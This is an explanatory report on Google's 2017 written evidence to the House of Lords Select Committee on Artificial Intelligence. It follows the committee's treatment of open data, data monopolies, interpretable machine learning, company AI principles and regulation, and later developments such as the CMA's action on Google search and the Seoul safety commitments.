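# Google's 2017 written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

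## The Lords inquiry and what Google sent it

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI) "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chaired the thirteen-member committee. Google sent it written evidence in 2017. The statement, AIC0225 in the parliamentary record, was one of 223 that the committee received. The committee published its findings in *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018.

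The members borrowed a government white paper's definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks which would otherwise require human intelligence. They had in mind narrow systems, each good at a limited range of tasks, and saw "little to no progress" towards a machine with the broad abilities of a person. The debate Google joined was therefore about the AI of 2017, such as software that reads X-rays, sorts email or flags card fraud.

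### How the inquiry worked

A select committee is a small group of members that the House appoints to study a subject and report back, but it cannot make law. This one existed for a single inquiry, with a deadline of 31 March 2018, and relied on outsiders for most of its facts. Anyone could send it a statement as written evidence, which the committee might accept, publish and cite. The committee also invited witnesses to give oral evidence by answering members' questions, usually in public at Westminster.

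By convention, the government responds in writing to a select committee's report, but it does not have to follow the recommendations. The UK Government's response to *AI in the UK* came from the business and culture departments and the new Office for Artificial Intelligence. The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. According to the official record of debates, Hansard's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018), the motion was that the House "takes note" of the report, wording that commits nobody to its contents. A company that writes to a select committee therefore has to persuade the members, who then have to persuade ministers.

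The committee issued its *Call for evidence* (2017) on 19 July, with a deadline of 6 September. It asked eleven questions about the pace of technical change, the effects on society, public understanding, industry, ethics, the role of government and lessons from other countries. Some were closely related to Google's own business. In question 7 the committee asked what to do about the "data-based monopolies of some large corporations", and in question 9 it asked when it is acceptable for an AI system to be a black box, meaning that people cannot see how it works. Question 10, on the role of the government, ended: "Should artificial intelligence be regulated? If so, how?"

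The committee asked for "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples. It said near the top of its call for evidence that responses "must not" exceed six sides of A4, but near the end that six pages were only "strongly preferred" and that a longer submission should include a one-page summary. Six pages allowed about half a page for each of the eleven questions, and the committee told respondents they need not answer them all. A gap in a submission is therefore weak evidence that its author was avoiding the subject.

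Google's submission was one of 223 that the committee eventually received. In October 2017 a House of Lords notice, *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, put the total so far at 207 and named Microsoft, IBM, Fujitsu and the governments of Canada and Japan among the contributors. Others included the Royal Society, a subsea technology firm and the Campaign Against Sex Robots. The committee also heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December.

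### What Google sent

Google's statement seems to have reached the committee late. Parliament's website gives each piece of evidence a file number, and the numbers rise through the autumn in step with the oral sessions. IBM's statement is 69668 and Microsoft's is 69654. Google's is 71367, just after the transcripts of the first oral session (71355 and 71356). *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (AI Business, 2017) dates that session to 10 October, which would put the arrival of Google's statement roughly five weeks past the deadline. The numbering is indirect evidence, since staff may have agreed a later date or been slow to log the file. The government's evidence has a higher number still, so Google was hardly the only late contributor.

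The committee cites Google's evidence at least six times in its 2018 report. Two of the citations, on open public data (paragraph 76) and interpretable systems (paragraph 100), are part of the larger arguments about data and transparency. The other four are about research and people, and in these it is possible to trace how the members used Google's evidence.

Google told the committee (paragraph 187) that AI had done well in the UK in considerable part because the government had a tradition of "supporting long term fundamental research", and that this should continue. The members agreed that the state has an important role, and asked the government to underwrite, and where necessary replace, European research funding after the UK left the European Union. They also worried that the popularity of deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and was behind most of the recent progress,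 might be drawing attention away from other branches of AI that could produce the next advance. Jonathan Penn, a historian of AI at Cambridge, had reminded them that neural networks themselves spent decades out of favour. The members therefore wanted public money to support a range of approaches, which is a more specific request than Google's case for fundamental research.

The committee's report quotes Google most prominently on digital skills (paragraph 239). Google said that making current and future workers "sufficiently skilled and well-versed in digital skills and technologies" was one of the most important steps towards sharing the benefits of AI. Few witnesses objected to this goal, but several thought the emphasis was wrong. Andrew Orlowski, executive editor of the technology news site The Register, complained that his children's primary school taught them algorithms every week but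 history only once or twice a term. Doteveryone, a think tank, distinguished digital skills, which let people perform tasks with technology, from digital understanding, which lets them see the wider context of those tasks. The committee's position was closer to Doteveryone's than to Google's. It called for better "digital understanding and data literacy" across society, and warned the government against expanding computing lessons at the expense of the arts and humanities.

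The remaining two citations are less significant. Paragraph 252 quotes Microsoft on the need to keep supporting teachers as they deliver a new computing curriculum, and a footnote lists Google, the online grocer Ocado and the games industry's trade body as holding a similar view. The committee also had evidence on this point from the Royal Society, which had found that the government met only 68% of its target for recruits to computing teacher training in England between 2012 and 2017. Ministers had since promised £84 million to train 8,000 computer science teachers. The committee welcomed the money and asked for a "greater sense of urgency".

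Paragraph 173 of the committee's report discusses the narrow range of people who work in AI. It says that companies are making efforts to address the problem, and a footnote cites evidence from Google and the accountancy firm PwC. The members evidently did not think those efforts were enough, since they immediately turned to what the government could do and recommended that publicly funded PhDs in AI go to more women and more students from ethnic minorities.

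In the evidence the committee cites, Google broadly argues that the UK is good at AI because the state paid for basic research over a long period, and that it should keep doing so. Google says workers need digital skills if everyone is to benefit, and teachers need help to teach those skills. It says open public data also helps, and points to its own work on interpretable systems and diversity. Most of the cited evidence concerns what AI needs to flourish.

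The points about skills and teachers answer question 3 of the call for evidence, on preparing the public. Diversity comes under question 8 on ethics, interpretable systems under question 9, and research under the first half of question 10. None of the six citations concerns the second half, on whether to regulate AI. In its passage on data monopolies, the committee names Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the dominant firms but does not cite Google's evidence. It cites IBM for the view that competition law can deal with dominance after it arises. Google may still have addressed both subjects fully, since the committee had 223 statements to draw on and used a small part of each.

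### Who spoke to the members in person

Companies had a large share of the oral sessions. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows that Nvidia, a chip designer, appeared beside an academic and Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre. IBM, SAP, Sage, Fujitsu, Ocado and Dyson also sent witnesses. Google did not send anyone, but witnesses came by invitation, so its absence may reflect the committee's choice as much as the company's.

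Because Google's evidence was written, the committee could not question it on, for example, how much research funding it thought sufficient. Questioning drew more detail from Jérôme Pesenti, who had co-written a review for the government that recommended at least 200 extra PhD places in AI. When the committee asked where the number came from, he said that he and his colleagues had revised it down after much discussion with civil servants, and that real demand ran into the thousands. Pressed further, he spoke of "tens of thousands" of places within a decade.

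The technology industry also had contact with the committee beyond written evidence. Two days after the call for evidence, techUK, the industry's trade body, told its members in *House of Lords AI Committee Call for Evidence* (2017) that it had already been working closely with the committee. It later hosted a round table for the peers. Microsoft submitted written evidence, and the committee visited its Cambridge research laboratory. Its director of technology policy, Carolyn Nguyen, also met Lord Clement-Jones informally.

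Google did answer questions in the House of Commons that winter, as part of a separate inquiry into algorithms. UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* lists Martin Wattenberg, a senior research scientist at Google, as a witness on 12 December 2017. According to Parliament's transcript, Wattenberg told the MPs that he hoped to offer "a technical and scientific perspective". Nguyen was also a witness.

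Google also sent that inquiry a written submission, which is easy to confuse with AIC0225. The Register, in *Transparent algorithms?* (2017), reported Google's argument in the submission that opening up the technology behind algorithmic decisions, even in a controlled setting, "magnifies the risk of gaming and hacking". Google made that argument to MPs, so it would be a mistake to quote it as part of the evidence to the Lords.

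### DeepMind's separate evidence

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought for a reported £650 million or less, filed its own written evidence, AIC0234. By 2017 both companies were subsidiaries of Alphabet. The committee visited DeepMind's offices in King's Cross on 13 September 2017, a week after the deadline for written evidence and almost a month before the first oral session. If the file numbers roughly reflect the order in which evidence arrived, the members visited DeepMind before they had Google's statement to read.

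The committee printed a note of the visit as Appendix 5 of the 2018 report. It also discussed DeepMind elsewhere in the report, and the health chapter has a box about the company's work with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a group of public hospitals. Alphabet therefore got more of the members' time than the list of oral witnesses suggests. But DeepMind spoke on its own behalf during the visit, about its research and its dealings with the health service, and its answers don't show what Google wrote in AIC0225.

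## The benefits of AI and access to data

Google's case for digital skills largely takes the benefits of AI for granted. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cites the company's evidence in six passages, none of which concerns a particular use of AI or an estimate of what AI is worth. The committee had many examples from other sources, including some Google products, which help to separate what AI was already doing from what people hoped it would do.

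### Benefits in use and benefits expected

The committee opened its report with a day in the life of an imaginary reader, and used footnotes to explain how close each event was to reality. Much of it was already ordinary by 2018. Google's Inbox and Microsoft Outlook sorted email by type and priority. Most digital map services predicted traffic with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Mastercard and Visa used the same technique to spot fraudulent spending, and some supermarket chains used it to forecast demand and cut waste. Radiology software was only "beginning to enter limited usage". For cars that detect a driver's mood, the committee's only evidence was facial recognition companies' claims about their own systems.

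In July 2016, a year before the inquiry began, Google (2016) announced that DeepMind's AI had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by 40%. The committee does not mention this result where it cites AIC0225, but it is a good example of a benefit already delivered. The figure covers only cooling, so the percentage saving on a data centre's total electricity use was smaller, and Google was reporting on its own buildings. But a company can measure such a saving directly from its meters, while nobody in 2017 could measure AI's effect on the national economy that way.

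Claims about the economy were mostly forecasts. In its response to the committee, the government wrote that AI "can drive efficiencies, boost productivity and accelerate innovation". The committee was more cautious, saying that growth in productivity was "not guaranteed" and that nobody should view AI as "a general panacea" for the UK's economic problems. It expected AI to enhance many jobs, eliminate many others and create some that nobody could yet name. It wanted the government to spend significantly on skills and retraining.

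Google had also asked for support on skills and research. It is less clear whether it asked for help with adoption. The committee wanted public bodies to encourage the use of AI through their purchasing, but it does not cite Google on the subject. Google's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (2024) called for widespread adoption, including by government, alongside a workforce strategy, more computing capacity and more data sharing. Of these, data sharing has the clearest link to Google's 2017 evidence.

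### The argument for open public data

The committee lists Google with four other witnesses, including DeepMind and the investment firm Balderton Capital, who thought the government could and should encourage the release of more public datasets. They also wanted it to develop standards for open data, which anyone may use and reuse free of charge. They argued, roughly, that AI needs data, that public bodies hold a lot of useful data, and that releasing it would let more people build AI systems.

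Hardly anyone disputed that AI needs data. Witnesses told the committee that decision trees usually need less than deep neural networks, though the networks can be more accurate if they have the right data. But the committee heard little to suggest that demand for data would fall. Making a dataset from scratch is also expensive. Mercedes Bunz of the University of Westminster gave the example of ImageNet, a database of around 14 million sorted images, which at its peak employed 48,940 people in 167 countries. Few start-ups could attempt a project of that size. Many need customers' data to build a service but need the service to attract customers.

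Public bodies hold useful data, but it is often in a poor state. The National Health Service (NHS) has some of the largest and most comprehensive collections of health records in the world, but in 2017 many were still on paper. Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, told the committee that it had an "abundance of labelled data", meaning data in which someone has already marked what each item is, such as a building or a road. It lacked the processing power to use it. Releasing public data therefore also means paying to digitise it and put it in common formats. According to Hansard's *Tuesday 24th April 2018* (2018), eight days after the committee's report came out, Baroness Grender, who had sat on the committee, asked whether the minister supported a framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018 and digital records in consistent formats by 2022.

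The best evidence that releasing data widens access came from Transport for London, which published live tube and bus departures that outside developers used to build apps such as Citymapper. This is a very favourable case, for two reasons that don't apply easily to medical records. Departure times raise few privacy problems because they don't describe people, and Transport for London gains when an app helps passengers plan a journey, whether or not the developer pays for the data.

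Wider access also does not necessarily mean more equal access, since anyone can use open data, including Google. The committee noted that combining datasets often makes them more valuable, and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, described how large technology companies profited from doing so. If that is right, a public dataset may be worth most to the company that already has the most private data to combine it with, though it still helps smaller companies. Several witnesses said that open data alone was not enough to offset large private datasets.

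Mike Lynch, a British software entrepreneur, disagreed that public data should be given away because it is useful. He called open data a "rather academic debate" that left out what the data was worth. He worried that the NHS would hand over records that exist nowhere else, and that an AI company could then hold it "to ransom" by building a product from them that the NHS would have to buy at whatever price the company set. He wanted the government to identify its "strategic data" and to insist on "favoured nation pricing" when it supplied such data, which normally entitles a customer to a price at least as good as anyone else's.

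Lynch's objection is strongest where a single company gets the data. If the NHS released the same records to everyone, several companies could build competing products, and none could easily charge whatever it liked. But the competitors would need the skills and computing power to use the data, and the NHS would have to be able to release it safely to everyone, which it usually cannot do with patient records. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute warned that AI could be very efficient at identifying patients from their records, even after their names had been removed. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, thought this too pessimistic and said that there was "anonymisation that is sufficient". The committee sided with Denham for most purposes.

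A fair price would answer part of Lynch's objection, but it was unclear how to set one. *Artificial intelligence is it good for our health* (2017), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's notice of a hearing that November, listed a question about how the parties to DeepMind's deal with the Royal Free hospitals had valued 1.6 million patient records. The committee asked two ministers, Matt Hancock and Lord Henley, about the value of public and personal data, and reported that neither answered.

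In its recommendations, the committee accepted the case for releasing data but added conditions that reflect Lynch's views more than Google's. It wanted public bodies to make data available to AI developers "wherever possible and appropriate", while taking account of its commercial value. It praised Transport for London for providing a single point of access with terms of use and privacy controls, an approach a little more restrictive than fully open data. For more sensitive data, it thought openness "too blunt an instrument" and looked to data trusts, agreed frameworks for sharing data between organisations. The people whose data a trust shared would need some way to make their views heard. The committee also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to help public bodies estimate what their data was worth, and to have the power to review the terms of large deals before anyone signed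 them.

### The dispute over data monopolies

Some witnesses supported open data because they hoped it would weaken data monopolies, in which one company controls so much useful data that others cannot compete. They worried about a feedback loop in which a service that uses machine learning improves as it collects more data, which attracts more customers, who then supply more data. Lynch told the committee that "data is everything in machine learning" and thought that a company with an early lead could build a strong defensive position. The committee gave web searches and the use of Android phones as examples of data that Google could generate for itself. It acknowledged in a footnote that "oligopoly" would be more accurate, since there were several such companies in the market.

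The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents employers, rejected the idea of data monopolies. It argued that data "has no intrinsic value in its raw sense" and that companies create the value through their expertise in processing and applying it. It also argued that data is "not a finite resource", since a charity can use the same dataset as a company, and that companies that pay to build and protect datasets have a right to seek a return. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed that there were no data-based monopolies, because customers who give their data to one company can also give it to another. Digital Catapult, the innovation centre, added that the large companies did not behave like typical monopolists. It said that they did not sell below cost to take market share and that few people would happily give up Google search.

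Two companies can use the same data without using it up, as these witnesses said, but they may not both be able to get it. A customer can easily give a second company an address, but a new search engine cannot ask very large numbers of people to repeat the searches and clicks that an established one has learned from. The CBI's argument about investment is also hard to reconcile with its argument about value. If companies deserve a return on the datasets they build, then those datasets are worth something, and the owner decides who may use them. The CBI could correctly reply that a finished dataset is no longer raw data, but the companies that worried the committee had both the data and the expertise.

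One possible remedy was to let people move their data from one company to another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from 25 May 2018, gave people a right to data portability, which in many cases let them ask a company for the personal data they had provided, in a form that another company's software could read. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought this could "enhance competition in a very healthy way". Bunz welcomed it too, but doubted that individuals moving their own data would ever produce a dataset large enough to build a business on. UK banks had just begun something similar under the Open Banking scheme, which required them to share a customer's financial data with other companies if the customer agreed. The committee wanted the government's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look urgently at extending the approach beyond finance.

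The committee's view on monopolies was closer to Lynch's than to the CBI's. It welcomed overseas technology companies' investment in the UK, but feared that their growing power would damage the country's own AI start-ups. Digital Catapult had counted about 600 of these, half of the total for Europe. The committee wanted the government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, to examine "proactively" how big technology companies used data and whether they were monopolising it, whereas IBM had preferred to wait until a problem arose.

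The committee's citations don't show whether AIC0225 discussed Google's own data. The committee attributes to Google support for opening up datasets held by public bodies. A company can consistently want the government to release public data while keeping its own data private, particularly if it accepts the CBI's view that investment earns a return. But releasing public data would not give others access to Google's search records.

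### The CMA and Google search

The CMA eventually acted on Google's position in search, through a process that began outside the committee. In 2019 the economist Jason Furman led a review of digital competition for the Treasury, which proposed special rules for companies with "strategic market status". Parliament put the idea into law in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under the Act, the CMA can designate a large company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance, without having to find that the company has broken the law. It can then impose rules of conduct on the company, which makes the system more proactive than the one IBM defended in 2017.

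In June 2025 the CMA proposed to designate Google as having strategic market status in general search. The Center for Data Innovation, which had told the Lords there were no data-based monopolies, responded with *Comments to the CMA on Its Proposed Google SMS Designation* (2025). Google opposed the plan. According to the CMA's *Summary of Google's oral representations*, the company wanted the designation to cover only services whose "primary purpose" is general search. Google also disputed that access to data was a barrier for its competitors. This was an old argument, but the CMA had the power to act on it. The CMA had provisionally left out Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and Google asked it to judge any later change by the same factors. The CMA confirmed the designation in October 2025.

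In 2026 it proposed four conduct requirements for Google, on fair ranking of search results, choice for users, the treatment of publishers and data portability. Google replied that some offered a "pragmatic way" to settle areas of contention, but that others were unjustified, lacked a proper legal or evidential basis and would harm consumers, investment and innovation in the UK. It also objected to the reporting duties, which it expected to create "near-constant regulatory red tape".

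Data portability is the requirement closest to what the committee discussed in 2018, because it would help people move their search data to another service. Bunz's doubt applies here too. A new search engine or AI company would receive the data one willing user at a time, and it might need data from a great many users before it could learn much.

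## Responsible development: what Google offered and what the committee asked for

In 2017, Google offered the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence voluntary commitments on building AI responsibly. Paragraph 100 of the committee's report cites this evidence and lists Google, IBM and Microsoft among the companies that had described "their commitment to developing interpretable machine learning systems", meaning systems whose behaviour people can understand. Google's example was Glassbox, a framework for building such systems.

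Glassbox was a research project, and Google could publish its results without promising to use them in any product. The wider commitment to interpretability was hard to check because the term had no agreed definition. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez, 2017), a position paper that Google lists among its research publications, found very little agreement on what interpretable machine learning is or how to measure it.

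Google was also a member of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with universities and charities. The committee describes the Partnership's working groups on best practice, its fellowships and its "AI Grand Challenges", none of which restricted what members could release. The committee's footnote on Google's diversity efforts gives no target or date, and the committee does not cite Google's evidence on safety or privacy. It cites no promise from Google on responsible development that an outsider could show had been broken.

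### How Glassbox works

Maya Gupta, a former professor of electrical engineering, ran the Glassbox team. According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning* (2017), live notes from a Google symposium that September, Gupta spoke about how to make machine learning do what its designers want. A biography from the Sloan Film Summit also describes the team's focus as "controllable machine learning". Control and interpretability overlap, since anyone who can predict how a system will respond to a change already understands part of it.

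Gupta and colleagues at Google described one such method in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2016). An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 1 using their income, *x*, and the length of their repayment record, *y*, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The system stores four scores, one for each extreme case:

- *a*: low income, short record
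- *b*: high income, short record
- *c*: low income, long record
- *d*: high income, long record

Everyone else gets a weighted average of the four, with more weight on the cases they most resemble:

score = (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*a* + *x*(1 − *y*)*b* + (1 − *x*)*y* *c* + *xy* *d*

Training means choosing the four numbers that best fit past loans. If the records include only a few rich applicants with long histories, and some of them happened to default, training might give *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.6, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.7. Among people with the longest records, the richest would then score lower than the poorest, which a bank would struggle to justify.

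The designer can prevent this by requiring that *b* is at least *a* and *d* is at least *c*. When income rises, the score changes at the rate (1 − *y*)(*b* − *a*) + *y*(*d* − *c*), and these rules keep both terms from being negative. More income can therefore never lower anyone's score, a property called monotonicity. Training under the rules might set both *c* and *d* to 0.75. In this case, the constraint removes the anomaly, and a typical applicant, halfway along both scales, still scores 0.575. The full method also passes each input through a simple learned curve first, so that an extra £1,000 can count for more at a low income than at a high one.

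The bank can promise applicants that a higher income will not count against them, and its staff can read all four numbers. But the table doubles in size with each extra input, so ten inputs need 1,024 numbers. Google's researchers avoided this by combining many small tables, which keeps the guarantee but makes the whole system harder to read. The designer also has to know whether a higher value of an input should raise or lower the result, which is easy for income but has no right answer for the brightness of one pixel in a photograph.

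### The committee's tests

The committee used "intelligibility" to cover both technical transparency and explainability. Technical transparency lets experts see how a system is built, for example by reading its source code. Explainability means the system can give the information and logic behind a decision.

Source code alone often does not show why a system made a particular decision, because the decision also depends on the data. Google told the Commons inquiry into algorithms, in a passage quoted by The Register, that reviewing an output requires the input, which may be personal information, and that removing people's identities makes it harder to check for bias. The Lords committee accepted that full technical transparency was difficult, perhaps impossible for some systems, and often unhelpful. But it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent kinds of AI in safety-critical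 settings, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy" (paragraph 99).

Requiring interpretable systems may reduce accuracy less than the committee feared. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin criticised a chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because the chart had no units on its axes and no data behind it. Rudin's argument is easier to accept for loan applications, where each input has a plain meaning, than for photographs, where the most accurate systems of the time were deep neural networks.

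The committee set a stricter test in paragraph 105. It said nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". It accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until someone found a solution.

Paragraph 105 went further than the Data Protection Bill, then before Parliament. The bill's safeguards covered only significant decisions based "solely on automated processing", while paragraph 105 has no exemption for systems that only advise. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. Software might help to detect child abuse, for example, but a person still decides what to do. Glassbox would not have met the requirements of paragraph 105. A rejected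 applicant could know that a higher income would not have hurt the application and still not know why the bank refused it.

Several witnesses thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decisions, which can themselves seem illogical or impenetrable. They had a good point. A doctor may make a correct diagnosis without being able to say exactly how, and delaying a more accurate system harms the patients it would have helped. Academics at the University of Edinburgh suggested licensing critical systems that pass standardised tests, however they work. But a test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and one widely used system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. People can also question a human decision-maker, although the answer may be a rationalisation.

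Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, offered a compromise that would accept some opacity where the benefits to society were large and people could be compensated for any loss, but require transparency where fundamental rights were at risk. This seems easier to apply than paragraph 105, which makes no allowance for benefits and does not define "full and satisfactory". The committee left the detail to guidance from the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and other expert bodies.

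Some guidance followed, though it came from an earlier recommendation in the review that Pesenti co-wrote. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019) set out good practice for organisations that use personal data, but was "not a statutory code". A parliamentary briefing, *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), still warned that it may be impossible to explain completely how some deep learning systems reach their outputs. Read literally, paragraph 105 meant that any such system with a substantial effect on people's lives should have been on hold.

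Google meanwhile began to sell AI Explanations, a set of tools that produce readable summaries of why a model made a decision, as Smolaks (2019) reported in *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit*. Such tools usually estimate how much each input contributed to the result. They can help spot errors, but Rudin objects that explanations of a black box made after the fact may not match what the model computed.

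### Google Photos and the Royal Free

One of the committee's examples of bias came from Google. In 2015 Google Photos, which sorts pictures by what they contain, labelled black people as gorillas. The committee reported in paragraph 112 that nearly three years later Google had still not fixed the underlying algorithms and had only disabled searches for gorillas. The committee relied on a report by Wired, and Google told the magazine that image labelling was still at an early stage and far from perfect.

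The workaround stopped users from seeing the offensive label, but it did not teach the software to tell people from gorillas. It also hid real gorillas, a small drawback. Better explanations would not necessarily have helped, because anyone could see that the label was wrong. To address bias, the committee recommended representative training data, more diverse teams of developers and a publicly funded competition to create tools for auditing datasets.

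The Royal Free deal raised a different problem, since the app at its centre did not use AI. DeepMind began working with the hospital trust in 2015 on Streams, which helps doctors detect acute kidney injury. The trust supplied the 1.6 million patient records so that DeepMind could test the app. The Information Commissioner's Office ruled against the trust, not DeepMind, for failing to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998.

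The trust got five years' free use of Streams in return for testing it. Doteveryone, a think tank, thought a public body without the skills to negotiate had given away a valuable public asset for nothing. DeepMind agreed that the NHS should get something back for its data but said there were "many ways to recognise and return value". In its *Brief for oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee*, Open Rights Group noted that DeepMind's NHS contracts claimed ownership of any intellectual property developed under them, and asked what that covered when the product was an insight drawn from data. "For nothing" is too strong, because free software is worth something to a hospital, but nobody had published a valuation to judge the exchange by.

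The committee said that some organisations were now reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable, and that the Royal Free deal had made this worse. The committee gave this as a practical reason for having an ethical code that everyone recognised.

### Why company principles were not enough

Google had not yet published AI principles, but many companies already had them. IBM had three, including that AI should augment human labour and not replace it, and the software company Sage had five. DeepMind had just set up an Ethics & Society unit.

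The committee praised this work but doubted that it changed what engineers did. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia how the company ensured that staff knew and followed its principles, he struggled to answer, saying that "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The committee suspected that others in the industry would struggle too, and worried that the fashion for principles would end in "meaningless box-ticking". Kriti Sharma, who had taken Sage's principles to 1,500 developers in London, said they would not work if companies acted alone.

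Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, expected the market to help, since companies that could show they had ethics boards and understood their own principles would attract more customers. Her argument depends on customers being able to tell whether an ethics board is effective, which is difficult from outside the company. The person a system assesses for a loan is also often not the customer who bought the system. Lynch thought that voluntary measures could not work while people disagreed about what was acceptable, and that only law would work.

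The committee chose a position between the two. It recommended a shared code for public and private organisations, with these principles as a starting point:

1. Developers should create AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. AI should not weaken people's privacy or their rights over data, whether they are affected singly, as a family or as a community.
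4. Every citizen is entitled to an education that helps them do well alongside AI, in their mental and emotional life as well as financially.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

The wording is as general as that of most company principles, but the committee wanted someone outside the companies to oversee compliance. An organisation that signed up could carry a seal of approval, and a body such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could withdraw it in extreme cases. The code would be voluntary at first, in keeping with the committee's view that AI-specific regulation was not yet appropriate, but could later become the basis for law.

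Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) described ministers' reply of 28 June as broadly supportive. In a UK Parliament transcript from a follow-up inquiry in 2020, Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told peers that 100 separate ethical codes and guidelines had nevertheless appeared since the original inquiry began. Kind thought there was by then general consensus on the principles, so the disagreement Lynch had pointed to was no longer the main obstacle.

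### Google's principles and the Seoul commitments

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, seven weeks after the committee's report. The principles followed staff protests over Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google set seven objectives, including safety, privacy, accountability and avoiding unfair bias. It also named four kinds of AI it would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

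The objectives were hard to check for the same reason as the 2017 commitment to interpretability. The ban on weapons was firmer, because if Google had sold a weapon, critics could have pointed to the sentence it had broken. The ban was also close to the committee's fifth principle, though it covered weapons in general and not only autonomous ones.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of four exclusions. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google may apply these strictly, but it now decides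 case by case on applications that the old list ruled out entirely.

By then Google had also made promises to governments in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. It and other developers agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before deployment. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to be open about how they did this, except where the information was dangerous or commercially sensitive, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in the assessments. These commitments are much more specific than anything the committee cites from Google's 2017 evidence, but they set no deadline for reporting on an individual model.

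The gap mattered in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, a document describing the model and its testing. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It later said it was meeting its Seoul commitments and that testers of Gemini 2.5 included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

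PauseAI (2025), which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, replied in an open letter to Google DeepMind that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". It also asked for a timetable for safety reports on all future models, the names of the outside testers and the dates of their work. PauseAI's definition of "deployed" is the better one, because the harm a model can do depends on who can use it, not on whether its maker calls it experimental. Because the report was late, the public had to rely on Google's word about the tests for several weeks, though the delay does not show that Google skipped them.

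In an answer of 2 July 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the technology minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers. Five days later, according to Parallel Parliament, an MP asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark gave the same reply, which did not say whether Google had complied.

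Google has since given more detail about its methods. An account in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes tests for risks such as offensive hacking, persuasion and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, as well as attacks staged by internal and external teams to find weaknesses. In January 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called Google's global head of human rights to answer questions on transparency, privacy, accountability and equality. The following month, the government said in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Google DeepMind would share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. That may help the institute examine new models, but it does not meet PauseAI's request that Google tell the public who tested each model and when.

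## Regulation by sector or rules for AI as such

Question 10 of the call for evidence asked whether the law should require more than voluntary promises. The Lords committee does not cite Google in its passage on regulation (paragraphs 372 to 387). Google's evidence to the Commons inquiry into algorithms is a good guide to its views at the time, though not to the wording of AIC0225.

### What Google told MPs

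At the Commons hearing on 12 December 2017, the chair, Norman Lamb, asked whether there should be regulation or only self-regulation, and whether regulation should be organised by sector or come from one overarching regulator. Under sector-based regulation, the bodies that already oversee each field, such as medicines or finance, also oversee the use of AI in it. Blanket AI-specific regulation would apply one set of rules to AI as a technology, whatever people use it for.

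According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Martin Wattenberg of Google said that "a lot of laws already apply" and that Google complied with them. He thought sector-by-sector regulation "makes much more sense in general". He said an algorithm is as broad a concept as a business process, so the right approach depends on the situation, the scale and the stakes. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft had just said much the same and added that there was room for self-regulation. Wattenberg agreed with her about existing laws but did not mention self-regulation.

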